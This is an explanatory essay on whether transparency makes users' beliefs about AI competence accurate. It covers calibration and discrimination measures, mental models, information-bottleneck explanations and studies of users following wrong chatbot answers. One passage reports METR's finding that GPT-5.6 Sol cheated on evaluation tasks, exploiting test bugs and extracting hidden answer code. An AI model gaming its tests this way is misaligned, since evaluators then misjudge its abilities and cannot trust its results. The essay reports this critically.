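# Transparency, users' beliefs about AI competence, and how much users need to understand

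## What it means for perceived competence to match actual competence

People who use an AI system form beliefs about what it does well and badly, and they act on those beliefs when they accept, check or ignore its answers. Transparency means any information users receive about a system's accuracy, confidence, limits, reasoning or internal state. Researchers in human factors, psychology and computer science have asked whether this information makes users' beliefs about the system's performance more accurate, and how much users must understand about how it works to judge it accurately and know what feedback it needs.

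*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's health assistant for the public, using written cases rather than real patients. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system that announced the study, describes one of the cases in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. A person with asthma tells ChatGPT Health her symptoms, and the reply mentions early warning signs of respiratory failure but advises her to wait rather than seek emergency treatment. A patient who received this reply would have to decide whether to follow it.

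Studies often fail to distinguish four things that bear on such a decision. Perceived competence is how likely the patient thinks the system is to be right about a case like hers. Actual competence is how often it gets such cases right under the conditions in which she uses it. Trust is her willingness to depend on the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether she accepts, changes, checks or ignores its advice.

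A user's belief about a system's competence can easily differ from her reliance on it. She may think its advice not to go to hospital is 90% likely to be right and still go, because a needless trip would take up an evening and a missed emergency could kill her. An observer who saw only the trip would wrongly conclude that she thought little of the system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people come to depend on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines, use a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Other factors can intervene between these steps. For example, an operator who has no time to engage the automation will not use it, however much he trusts it.

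Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct in theory, but Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. Users also struggle to separate related concepts. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 AI predictions about skin lesions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy, and the participants could hardly tell the three apart. Perhaps a layperson looking at a mole has only one impression to report, or perhaps three similar questions in a row invite similar answers. In either case, a trust score is a poor substitute for asking people how likely they think an answer is to be right.

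### Calibration and discrimination

When a study does ask for that probability, it can compare the answers with the system's record in two ways. Calibration measures how closely the user's probabilities match how often the system is right. If a user is well calibrated, 80% of the answers they consider 80% likely to be right are right. Discrimination measures how well the user distinguishes the system's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how high their probabilities are on average.

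The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) computed it for machine predictions by sorting them into ten bins according to their stated probability, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used the same idea, with any number of bins, for neural networks. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, applied it to people's beliefs about the answers of language models:

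$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|conf(B_m) - acc(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins, and *B_m* is the set of answers whose stated probability falls in bin *m*. *conf* is the average belief in that bin, and *acc* is the share of its answers that were right. A perfect score is zero. Because the formula takes absolute differences, overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size produce the same error. ECE also needs a lot of data. Steyvers and colleagues had 40 ratings from each participant, too few to fill the bins, so they computed ECE for whole groups, which can look well calibrated even when their members err in opposite directions.

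Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties conventionally count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A user's beliefs can be well calibrated without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a system gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a user, Ana, rates every answer 70% likely to be right. All 100 answers fall into one bin, where her average belief and the share of right answers are both 0.70, so her calibration error is zero. But because she rates every answer the same, her AUC is 0.5 and she cannot tell which 30 answers to check. If she has time to check 30, she may as well pick them at random, and on average she will find 9 of the 30 errors.

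Ben uses the same system and is overconfident. He rates 70 of the answers 95% likely to be right, and 66 of them are. He rates the other 30 answers 80% likely to be right, and only 4 of them are. His average belief is 90.5%, against a true rate of 70%. His calibration error is 0.205, and nearly all of it comes from the lower-rated group, which contributes 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.13) = 0.20. But his AUC is about 0.90. If he uses his 30 checks on the answers he rated lowest, he finds 26 of the 30 errors and leaves 4 in his work, compared with about 21 for Ana.

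So Ben is safer than Ana when checking is possible, but only if he does check. Under a rule such as "check whatever seems less than 75% likely to be right", Ben would check nothing and keep all 30 errors, while Ana would check all 100 answers and save no work. When nobody can check and the only choice is whether to use the system, Ana has the better belief because she knows that three in ten answers will be wrong.

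The same split applies to a system's confidence score, its own estimate, in numbers or words, of the chance that its output is right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for picking out errors. In the studies they reviewed, confidence scores on factual questions mostly reached an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the right ones. At an AUC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. Some of the reviewed figures come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are older models, so the range may have moved, but that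 would not change the simulated loss at a given AUC. A user who has only the score to go on cannot rank answers better than the score does.

### Appropriate trust, misuse and disuse

Long before chatbots, Lee and See drew a similar distinction for trust in automation. They consider trust appropriate when it matches what the automation can do, and calibration and resolution are two aspects of this match. Calibration is how well trust matches the system's capabilities overall. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, so a person with poor resolution trusts a mediocre system almost as much as an excellent one. Resolution is closely related to discrimination. Yona and colleagues note that cognitive scientists, who also use the term "resolution", have argued that it is more informative than calibration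 about how well people judge their own knowledge.

Lee and See's remaining term, specificity, has two forms. Functional specificity means that a person's trust applies to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole. Temporal specificity means that trust changes with the system's performance from moment to moment.

ChatGPT Health shows why functional specificity matters. Three physicians independently set the right level of urgency for 60 written cases, and researchers collected 960 of the system's replies to variations on them. According to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians, the system did well on cases of moderate urgency, but recommended too little urgency for 52% of true emergencies and too much for 65% of non-urgent cases. A user who had judged the system by its advice on moderate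 cases might have a quite accurate belief about its overall competence, but that belief would mislead her in an emergency.

The terms for the resulting behaviour, misuse and disuse, are older. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, and linked it to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people reject capabilities that would have helped them. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

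For AI answers, overreliance means accepting wrong outputs and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Researchers can count both, but a single accepted error is weak evidence that a user's trust was too high. Unless she can always tell right answers from wrong ones or checks everything, she will accept some wrong answers. Ben, with his 30 well-placed checks, still accepts 4.

### Why actual competence is not one number

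All of these measures compare a belief with a benchmark, and the benchmark depends on the task, the tools and the scoring. METR (2026), which tests frontier AI models, encountered this dependence in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation estimates how long an expert takes on each task, then fits a logistic curve to the model's results.

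GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same agent harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimates the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if it counts such attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours for the lowest and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one, partly because discarding the attempts leaves no data on several long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement and adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model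 cheats.

For someone who wants working software, a solution that passes because the model found the answer instead of working it out is a failure, so the lowest figure is the relevant one. But even that figure only measures performance on METR's tasks in METR's harness. A user who believes it may still be some way off about how well the model performs on her own work with her own tools.

Some questions have no benchmark against which to measure an AI's competence. Benk and Sokol point out that calibration requires a fixed reference point and someone who can say whether an output was correct. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail with a storm coming. A map can show which path is shorter, but nothing comparable can show which path she should take, or whether she should turn back. An AI adviser may also change her goals during the conversation, and with them the standard for judging its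 advice. Calibration error and AUC therefore suit questions with settled answers, and researchers who apply them to open-ended advice must first decide what would count as right.

### Kinds of transparency and kinds of understanding

What users can learn about a system ranges from a single figure on its packaging to readings from its interior. In order of depth, with examples from the skin-lesion study of Ventura and colleagues, the kinds are:

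1. Stated accuracy is a figure for the system as a whole. Participants learned it in everyday terms before they began.
2. Stated limits tell users where or how the system fails. One group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal while the lesion stayed the same.
3. Confidence per answer comes with each output. Participants saw a melanoma score from 0 to 100 and a separate reliability score, which was low when an image was unlike the model's training images. The two could conflict: one prediction combined a melanoma score of 98 with a reliability score of 11.
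4. An explanation of an answer gives reasons for that particular output. In the study this was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the prediction. With a language model it may be a written justification or a reasoning trace, meaning the intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer, when the interface shows them.
5. A display of internal state shows readings of what happens inside the network as it works. Ventura and colleagues computed their reliability score from such readings, but participants saw only the finished number.

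Without a confidence score, users have to infer a model's confidence from its wording. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the risk with an invented example. A model gives its chosen answer, which is wrong, a 46% probability of being correct, but a user who has read the model's explanation puts that probability at 95%.

An explanation can be fluent without being faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the output. In the asthma case, the warning signs in the explanation contradicted the advice, so the explanation was at best an incomplete account of where the advice came from. A nurse might have caught the contradiction, but a patient who did not know what the signs implied could easily have read it as evidence of thoroughness.

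Users turn what they learn from these sources into a mental model, an internal picture of how the system behaves, and use it to predict what the system will do. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model also helps users know the system's limits. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) draws on the design theorist Donald Norman's observation that mental models are often incomplete and unstable and favour simple rules. Products built on large language models (LLMs) add to the problem, because users may not know where the underlying LLM ends and the application begins.

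Functional understanding is knowing what a system will do in which circumstances, while mechanistic understanding is knowing the internal process that produces the behaviour. Mount Sinai reports that ChatGPT Health handles textbook emergencies such as stroke well but struggles when the danger is less obvious. The asthma patient would need only functional understanding to know this, and it would be reason enough to distrust the advice to wait. Whether functional understanding is enough in general is debatable.

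## Theoretical arguments about how much a user must understand

A large language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Reading out just one hundred billion of them at one per second would take more than 3,000 years, and it wouldn't show how the weights act together. Nobody who uses such a model fully understands its mechanism, so the useful question is how much partial understanding is enough.

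### Why full understanding is out of reach

Developers cannot always give users the understanding they lack. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), which lists guidelines for designers, warns that even developers may not know precisely how their AI works. In other cases, the AI's reasoning can be known but is hard to explain in terms users would follow.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give a philosophical reason to expect this to last. They argue that human understanding tends towards a few simple principles partly because people have to show what they know to earn trust and have to teach it to students. A system that learns only to predict accurately has to do neither, so they expect it to tend towards "opaque understanding", which combines high predictive power with a complexity that nobody can communicate. If they are right, there may be no short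 account of a large model for its developers to find, though the argument doesn't prove this. Machine learning does penalise complexity to stop models from fitting noise, but a model can be simple enough to satisfy that penalty and still be far too complicated to explain in a short conversation.

The remaining obstacle is limited attention. Donald Norman observed that people have very little ability to "run" their mental models, that is, to work out in their heads what a device will do next. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) adds that a person who receives too much explanation may take in only part of it, or none. But of the studies it reviews, some found that transparency increased mental workload, some that it reduced workload by giving people information they needed, and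 some that it had little effect. So although limited attention is a good argument against complete explanations, it is a poor argument against transparency in general.

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) goes further, arguing that people may also need trust precisely because explanation is difficult, whereas researchers usually assume that explanation comes before trust. The argument seems right, but a user who cannot have an explanation can still have evidence of how often the system is correct.

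She may also be able to predict it. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, point out that most people could guess how a large language model would answer if someone asked it whether a social media post was about politics. The number of parameters makes no difference to this, because the person and the model share the concept of politics. (Their experiment, in which people predicted how algorithms would rank posts, supports the point for concepts that people recognise and apply as the algorithm does.)

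### Why it may not be necessary

The argument that users do not need to understand how a system works goes back to research on much simpler machines. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman says that the purpose of a mental model is to let a person understand and anticipate how a system behaves. The model must be functional, but it does not have to be technically accurate and usually is not.

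His evidence came from watching people think aloud while doing arithmetic on pocket calculators. They pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing. Some had odd theories about what the extra presses did. But the habit worked on every machine, took only a few keystrokes, and spared them from remembering what each calculator needed. Vague models also caused problems. One woman would not use the calculator's memory because she was unsure what the clear button would erase.

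A user of an AI system could adopt a similar rule and check every answer. That takes far more effort than pressing a button twice, so she has more to gain from a mental model of the system that is good enough for her to decide which answers to check.

Popowski and colleagues illustrate the argument with a refrigerator, whose owner can have a good mental model of the controls without knowing how the refrigeration cycle works. They cite Norman, but his own refrigerator story is about misleading controls. Essence of Software's *conceptual models*, a critical discussion of the example, quotes his complaint that he could hardly regulate the temperature because "the controls suggest a false conceptual model". The controls seemed to set the fridge and the freezer separately. According to the critique, more accurate labels would have been "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio". Because the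 temperature took about a day to settle after each change, learning how the controls worked by trial and error could take a week.

Norman's version is more useful for thinking about AI. The owner did not need to understand thermodynamics, but he did need to know that the two controls interacted behind the panel, and he would learn this only slowly from daily use. Essence of Software objects that better labels would have corrected the owner's beliefs but left the temperature almost as hard to set, because the real fault was a lack of suitable controls. More generally, an accurate belief about a system is of limited use to someone who cannot act on it.

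UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a brief overview of the subject, sensibly distinguishes functional models, which are good for everyday use, from structural models, which represent how the parts fit together and are good for dealing with breakdowns. People have difficulty acquiring structural models from use alone. The argument that users don't need to understand the mechanism is therefore strong while a system works as usual, and weaker when it doesn't.

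### Weighing an explanation against its cost

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah use a method from information theory, the information bottleneck, to say how much detail an explanation should have. It chooses the explanation that will

$$\text{maximise}\quad I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

*X* is the full description of a situation. *Y* is what the user wants to predict, which in the study was a reward, the score that an AI agent receives in a given situation and tries to maximise. *Z* is the explanation, a coarser description that groups some situations together. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *I(Y;Z)* is how much the explanation reveals about the reward, and *I(X;Z)*, the explanation's complexity, is how much detail about the situation it carries. *β* sets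 how heavily each bit of complexity counts against an explanation. A user with little time has a high *β* and should get a coarse explanation.

In their experiments, Sanneman and colleagues measured distortion instead of *I(Y;Z)* because a measure in bits does not reflect the size of an error. Distortion is the mean squared error of the best possible prediction of the reward from the explanation.

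A small invented case shows how the quantities behave. Four situations are equally likely, and their rewards are 10, 9, 1 and 0.

| Explanation | Complexity | Best guess | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 5 | 20.5 |
| "High" (10, 9) or "low" (1, 0) | 1 bit | 9.5 or 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Extreme" (10, 0) or "middling" (9, 1) | 1 bit | 5 either way | 20.5 |
| The exact situation | 2 bits | 10, 9, 1 or 0 | 0 |

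Telling the user whether the reward is "high or low" takes one bit and removes almost 99% of the squared error. A second bit removes only the remaining 0.25. "Extreme or middling" is also true and just as complex, but it removes none of the error, because the user still guesses 5 every time. The original formula scores the two explanations equally because each reveals one bit about the reward, whereas measuring squared error distinguishes them.

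The example leaves out rare disasters. If a fifth situation came up once in 1,000 cases with a reward of −1,000, and the word "low" covered it too, the mean squared error would rise to almost 1,000, nearly all of it from that situation. A separate warning would remove that error and add only about 0.01 bits of complexity, so anyone trying to reduce squared error should include it. But someone who measures only bits would see a benefit of about 0.01 bits and might well leave it out. Neither method can produce the warning if the situation never appeared in the data. The figure of 0.01 bits also understates the burden on the user, who has to remember the warning through hundreds of uneventful cases.

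To test whether these quantities correspond to anything in people's minds, Sanneman and colleagues ran online experiments in two domains, with 45 usable participants in each. In one, participants saw a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward. The rewards either decreased smoothly from a peak or were random. In the other, the reward depended on the amount of blue in a colour. The explanations were heat maps that divided the squares or colours into one to eight regions. Some maps followed the true rewards. Others followed something irrelevant, such as a square's horizontal position, which gave them equal complexity but higher distortion.

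Participants then ranked features by importance, which tested whether they understood what the reward depended on. They also drew the best route through a grid, which tested whether they could turn that understanding into a policy, and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

Higher distortion went with worse feature rankings in both domains, with correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 in the two grids and −0.47 and −0.40 for the two colour rules. Higher distortion also went with worse drawn routes in the grids (−0.68 and −0.63), but the correlation was not statistically significant for colours. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this may be because some people found the best route by luck, and because participants had to apply what they learned from a colour chart to a separate grid. In the grid domain, the heat map was on the task grid itself. More complex explanations went with higher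 workload when the researchers pooled the data within each domain, but when the four reward rules were analysed separately, the correlation was significant only for the random grid (0.53).

The link between distortion and feature ranking is not very surprising, since people can hardly rank features that the explanation has blurred. The failure in the colour domain is more instructive because it shows that an explanation can contain the right information and still not help someone who has to translate it before acting. It is unclear how far these findings apply to chatbots, because the researchers generated their explanations from the true reward function, and nobody has an equivalent account of where a large language model will go wrong. Rewards are still relevant to such models, because people who train them through feedback are in effect teaching them what to aim for.

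### Deriving what a user needs from her task

To use the information bottleneck, someone must choose *Y*, the thing worth predicting. Human factors researchers have a way to choose it. Sanneman and colleagues describe Mica Endsley's framework, which divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them next. Designers can start with a user's decision, identify what she must project to make it, and then identify what she must comprehend and perceive to make that projection.

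The asthma patient from the ChatGPT Health test has to decide whether to follow the advice to wait. She needs to notice the symptoms in the reply, understand that they are signs of approaching respiratory failure, and predict what will happen to her breathing if she waits. She also needs to judge whether the system tends to be wrong about cases like hers. A hospital manager deciding whether to offer the service to patients needs error rates for each level of urgency, and may never read a reply. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) draws the same general distinction between people who use a system for decision support, who must judge it case by case, and people who delegate to it, as in a self-driving car, who choose whether to trust it as a whole.

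The patient and the manager don't need to know how the network works internally. An engineer who has to fix the fault does, because she must predict what a change to the model would do. Someone who gives the system feedback needs to know less than the engineer but more than the patient or the manager. If the system told the patient to wait because it missed a symptom, pointing out the symptom is useful, but this won't help if the system took the symptom into account and gave too little weight to the danger. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so the person correcting it needs some idea of the cause.

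How much a user must understand also depends on the stakes. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) notes that a person might accept a limited understanding of a model's performance for a low-risk task but would not for a high-risk one.

An advantage of this approach is that researchers can test it by questioning people at various points during a task to see what they have perceived, comprehended and projected. But the list of needs depends on how well its author foresaw them. The patient's and the manager's projections also assume that the system will keep behaving as it has so far.

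### The case for deeper understanding

The best argument for deeper understanding is that a system's past accuracy may not carry over to new kinds of questions. Suppose a system has answered 300 questions without a mistake. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% on questions of the same kind, and the record establishes nothing about questions of another kind. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, adds that AI systems may reach correct decisions for incorrect reasons, and that people have difficulty noticing this. Incorrect reasons that happen to give correct answers may stop doing so when conditions change.

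Queloz and Beckmann argue that people want robust competence from a pilot or a doctor, meaning competence that holds up in new situations, and look for understanding as a proxy for it. Nobody can observe robust competence directly, because any track record covers only a small number of possible cases, most of them routine. Two students may have identical exam results although one has grasped the subject and the other has memorised the answers. To check for understanding, people ask for the principle behind an answer, pose a what-if question or try a particularly hard case, and in a few minutes learn something that years of routine performance might not have revealed.

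The proxy works, on this account, because to understand a domain is to have a mental model of its structure that predicts new cases. Whatever a person can predict she does not need to store separately, so a good model also compresses. Queloz and Beckmann express this with description lengths. A model *M* compresses a set of observations *D* if

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

where *L(M)* is the number of bits needed to state the model, *L(D | M)* is the number needed to state whatever the model fails to predict, and *L(D)* is the cost of listing all the observations without a model. Kepler's three laws compress two decades of planetary records in this sense.

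Applied to a user's beliefs about an AI system, the formula gives functional understanding a fairly precise meaning. "Good at textbook emergencies, worse at subtle ones" is a very short *M* that makes many of ChatGPT Health's replies less surprising. But a rule can fit past observations and fail on future ones. A deeper explanation can cover more cases. Kepler could predict where the planets would be without knowing why they moved as they did. Newton's laws explained why, and also covered moons, comets and falling objects. Similarly, a user who only uses an AI system for the kinds of cases their rule already covers loses little by not knowing why the rule works.

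Understanding is harder to use as a proxy for competence in machines than in humans. Queloz and Beckmann say that the signs of understanding are reliable because, at least for humans, it is hard to keep producing them without understanding. A language model's explanation can be fluent without being faithful, so it is weaker evidence than a student's explanation would be. Hard cases and what-if questions remain useful, provided that someone can check the answers. The account is also a philosophical hypothesis, to be judged more by argument than by data.

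One response to unfaithful explanations is to stop using systems that need them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took this position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards cannot match it completely, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. For decisions such as bail, she wanted models that people can read directly, and she denied that these must be less accurate. Her argument is strong when a decision depends on a few meaningful facts, such as age and previous convictions. It is much weaker for a chatbot that has to answer almost anything in ordinary language, because no readable list of rules could plausibly do this.

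Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on aligning AI with human reasoning, want AI systems not only to be readable but also to reason as their users would with enough time and information, and to report this reasoning faithfully. In one of their examples, a physician must use AI to decide which dying patient receives a kidney. The question is whether she would prefer a system that decides as she would when calm and rested, or one that makes similar decisions by a method she understands but finds foreign.

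A difference between how an AI and its user reason can matter even if their decisions have agreed so far. Researchers often model moral choices as weighted sums of features, but when they interviewed people, many described rules with thresholds instead. For example, a physician might never give a kidney to a patient whose surgical risk exceeds some limit. A system that uses a weighted sum could match her decisions for years, then choose a patient far above the limit because he scored so well on everything else. She could have predicted this if she had known how the system reasoned, but not from its past decisions.

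Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 people in the United States, asking them to assume that all the systems on offer were equally accurate. About 87% could imagine situations in which they would prefer a system that reasons like a human. A clear majority preferred such a system in five of the 16 domains they were asked about, including bail decisions, medical allocations and military targeting. Many had no preference for weather forecasts. The wording may have encouraged people to choose the human-like system, since the survey described it as mirroring "a thoughtful, informed person" and the alternative as possibly "unfamiliar or foreign". These preferences do not show that people judge a human-like system more accurately. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that no study has directly tested their hypothesis that familiar reasoning makes explanations easier to understand.

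Another reason for caution is that a system that reasons like its user will probably make some of the same mistakes she would, and she is least likely to catch those. Keswani and colleagues themselves note that AI with a different approach can detect errors that humans miss.

### Relying on tested but opaque systems

Philosophers of medicine have answered the demand for deeper understanding by pointing to what doctors already do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London observed that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They relied on evidence that it worked, and London thought that careful testing of an AI system's accuracy should likewise matter more than the ability to explain how the system works.

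This argument is persuasive only for a fixed product with a measurable outcome. Aspirin is the same compound every year, but *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* reminds designers that AI products can change over time, so last year's trial may describe a system that no longer exists. A trial also needs an outcome to measure, such as whether a patient's headache went away, and no measurable outcome would settle who deserved the kidney.

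In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued more generally that a doctor can be justified in believing the output of an opaque algorithm if the process behind it is reliable. She can have evidence of that from validation, robustness tests, the algorithm's history of use and expert knowledge. They added that a reliable result does not settle what the doctor ought to do with it. Another limit is that a process is reliable for some class of cases, and someone has to choose the class. A doctor who had to judge ChatGPT Health's advice in an emergency, but knew only its overall record, would have a justified belief about the wrong class of cases.

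*Trust in AI* (2022) turns the same idea into advice for developers. Its full title states that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. The paper recommends that developers who have to choose should make evidence about a model's behaviour understandable, through "behavior certificates", and leave the model itself opaque. Because end users may not know what to do with an interpretable model, it says developers should prepare the certificates for them and also let them try the model. However, a certificate covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and a developer certifying its own product has a motive to test what the product does well.

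Outside auditors could correct for that motive, and their knowledge could reduce how much users need to understand, just as most people take lifts without having inspected the cable. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) says that standards, regulation and public understanding have each, in different eras, narrowed the gap between what a technology was and what the public believed about it. Users seem willing to accept such an arrangement. *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users want explained, found that people usually lacked the knowledge to judge an AI's decision process, and most of them asked for its tested accuracy instead. Some also relied on endorsements, the company's reputation or the size of the training dataset. A large dataset guarantees little, so users who rely on such substitutes still need help choosing good ones.

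This division of labour has two limits. Auditors can pass on only what they know, and if even the developers cannot explain a model, an auditor may have only a longer track record to go on. The user also has to decide whether the audit applies to her case. An auditor could truthfully certify that ChatGPT Health recognises textbook emergencies, but the asthma patient could rely on the certificate only if she knew whether hers was a textbook emergency, which is close to what she was asking the system.

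## Surveys and observations of what users believe without added transparency

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually have some idea of how good it is, even if they have never seen an audit or a confidence score. Surveys usually measure only this belief. Experiments can also measure how often the AI is right, but researchers often choose the questions because the AI would get them wrong.

### What surveys ask

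Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. When it asked "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% said yes. It then asked users and non-users different questions, some of which relate to perceived competence.

| Question | Asked of | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is "I don't trust them to give accurate information" a reason for not using chatbots? | 2,502 non-users | 45% major reason, 30% minor reason, 23% not a reason |
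| How confident are you in your ability to use chatbots? | 2,605 users | 37% extremely or very, 46% somewhat, 16% not too or not at all |
| Does using chatbots help or hurt how informed you are? | 2,605 users | 58% helps, 32% neither, 10% hurts |
| Do you ever use chatbots to get medical advice? | 2,605 users | 42% yes |

The question about distrust is the closest to one about accuracy, but it does not measure how accurate non-users think chatbots are. Someone who thinks chatbots are right 60% of the time could give distrust as a major reason for not using them, and so could someone who thinks they are right 95% of the time but wants certainty. More non-users gave lack of interest (60%) or concern about their personal information (54%) as a major reason than gave distrust, so correcting their beliefs about accuracy might not persuade many of them to start using chatbots.

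The users' answers are also hard to compare with a chatbot's record. People who had believed a series of false answers would feel better informed too. About a fifth of American adults get medical advice from chatbots, and a general impression of accuracy may be a poor guide to a particular medical case, as with ChatGPT Health.

Pew's published questions do not cover how often people think chatbots are right or how they think chatbots produce answers. Beliefs about the process could affect how people interpret an answer. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up stored facts, for example, might expect either the right answer or none, and so be unprepared for an invented one. But Norman's calculator users showed that people can have odd theories about a machine and still use it successfully. A survey would therefore need to cover both process and accuracy to show whether people who are wrong about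 one tend to be wrong about the other.

### How often people follow wrong answers

Experiments can compare how people use an answer with whether it was right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

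In the first experiment, 359 people solved the problems in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some problems and the obvious wrong answer to others, each time with a short rationale. Participants with access to the chat opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8%.

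These figures suggest very poor discrimination. If following an answer counts as a high rating and overriding it as a low one, the AUC is about 0.56, barely better than guessing. This measures reliance, not belief, and it excludes anyone too suspicious to open the chat.

The 79.8% also overstates how often the AI misled people. Participants who worked alone got only 45.8% of the problems right, so many who "followed" a wrong answer would probably have given the same answer without the AI. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the AI's influence. Accuracy rose to 71.0% on problems where the AI was right and fell to 31.5% where it was wrong. These figures include the problems on which people never opened the chat.

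Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. However, they did not observe scrutiny directly. When they pooled their three experiments, they counted it as surrender whenever a participant adopted an AI's error. This happened in 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted the AI and it was wrong. A participant who checked the reasoning carefully but missed the flaw would also count as having surrendered.

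Participants with access to the AI also rated their confidence in their answers higher, at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone. Because the AI was wrong about half the time, participants with access were only about 51% accurate. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 points for people working alone, so most of the overconfidence on these problems was present without the AI.

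People with higher scores on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow wrong answers. Trust may have led them into error, but they filled in the questionnaire after the task, so following the AI may have raised their trust instead. Their trust could also have been reasonable in a sense, because someone who had seen chatbots solve similar puzzles correctly had no reason to suspect that this one had hidden instructions to fail.

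Another of the experiments, with 450 people, suggests that the behaviour can change. Some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately after each problem whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%). By the same rough calculation as before, the AUC rises from 0.54 to 0.67. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show whether the improvement came from the money, which could have given them a reason to check, or from the feedback, which could have taught them that this AI was unreliable.

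Even so, participants were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong. People who override more errors but feel no less sure of the errors they accept still have little to help them decide what to check next.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

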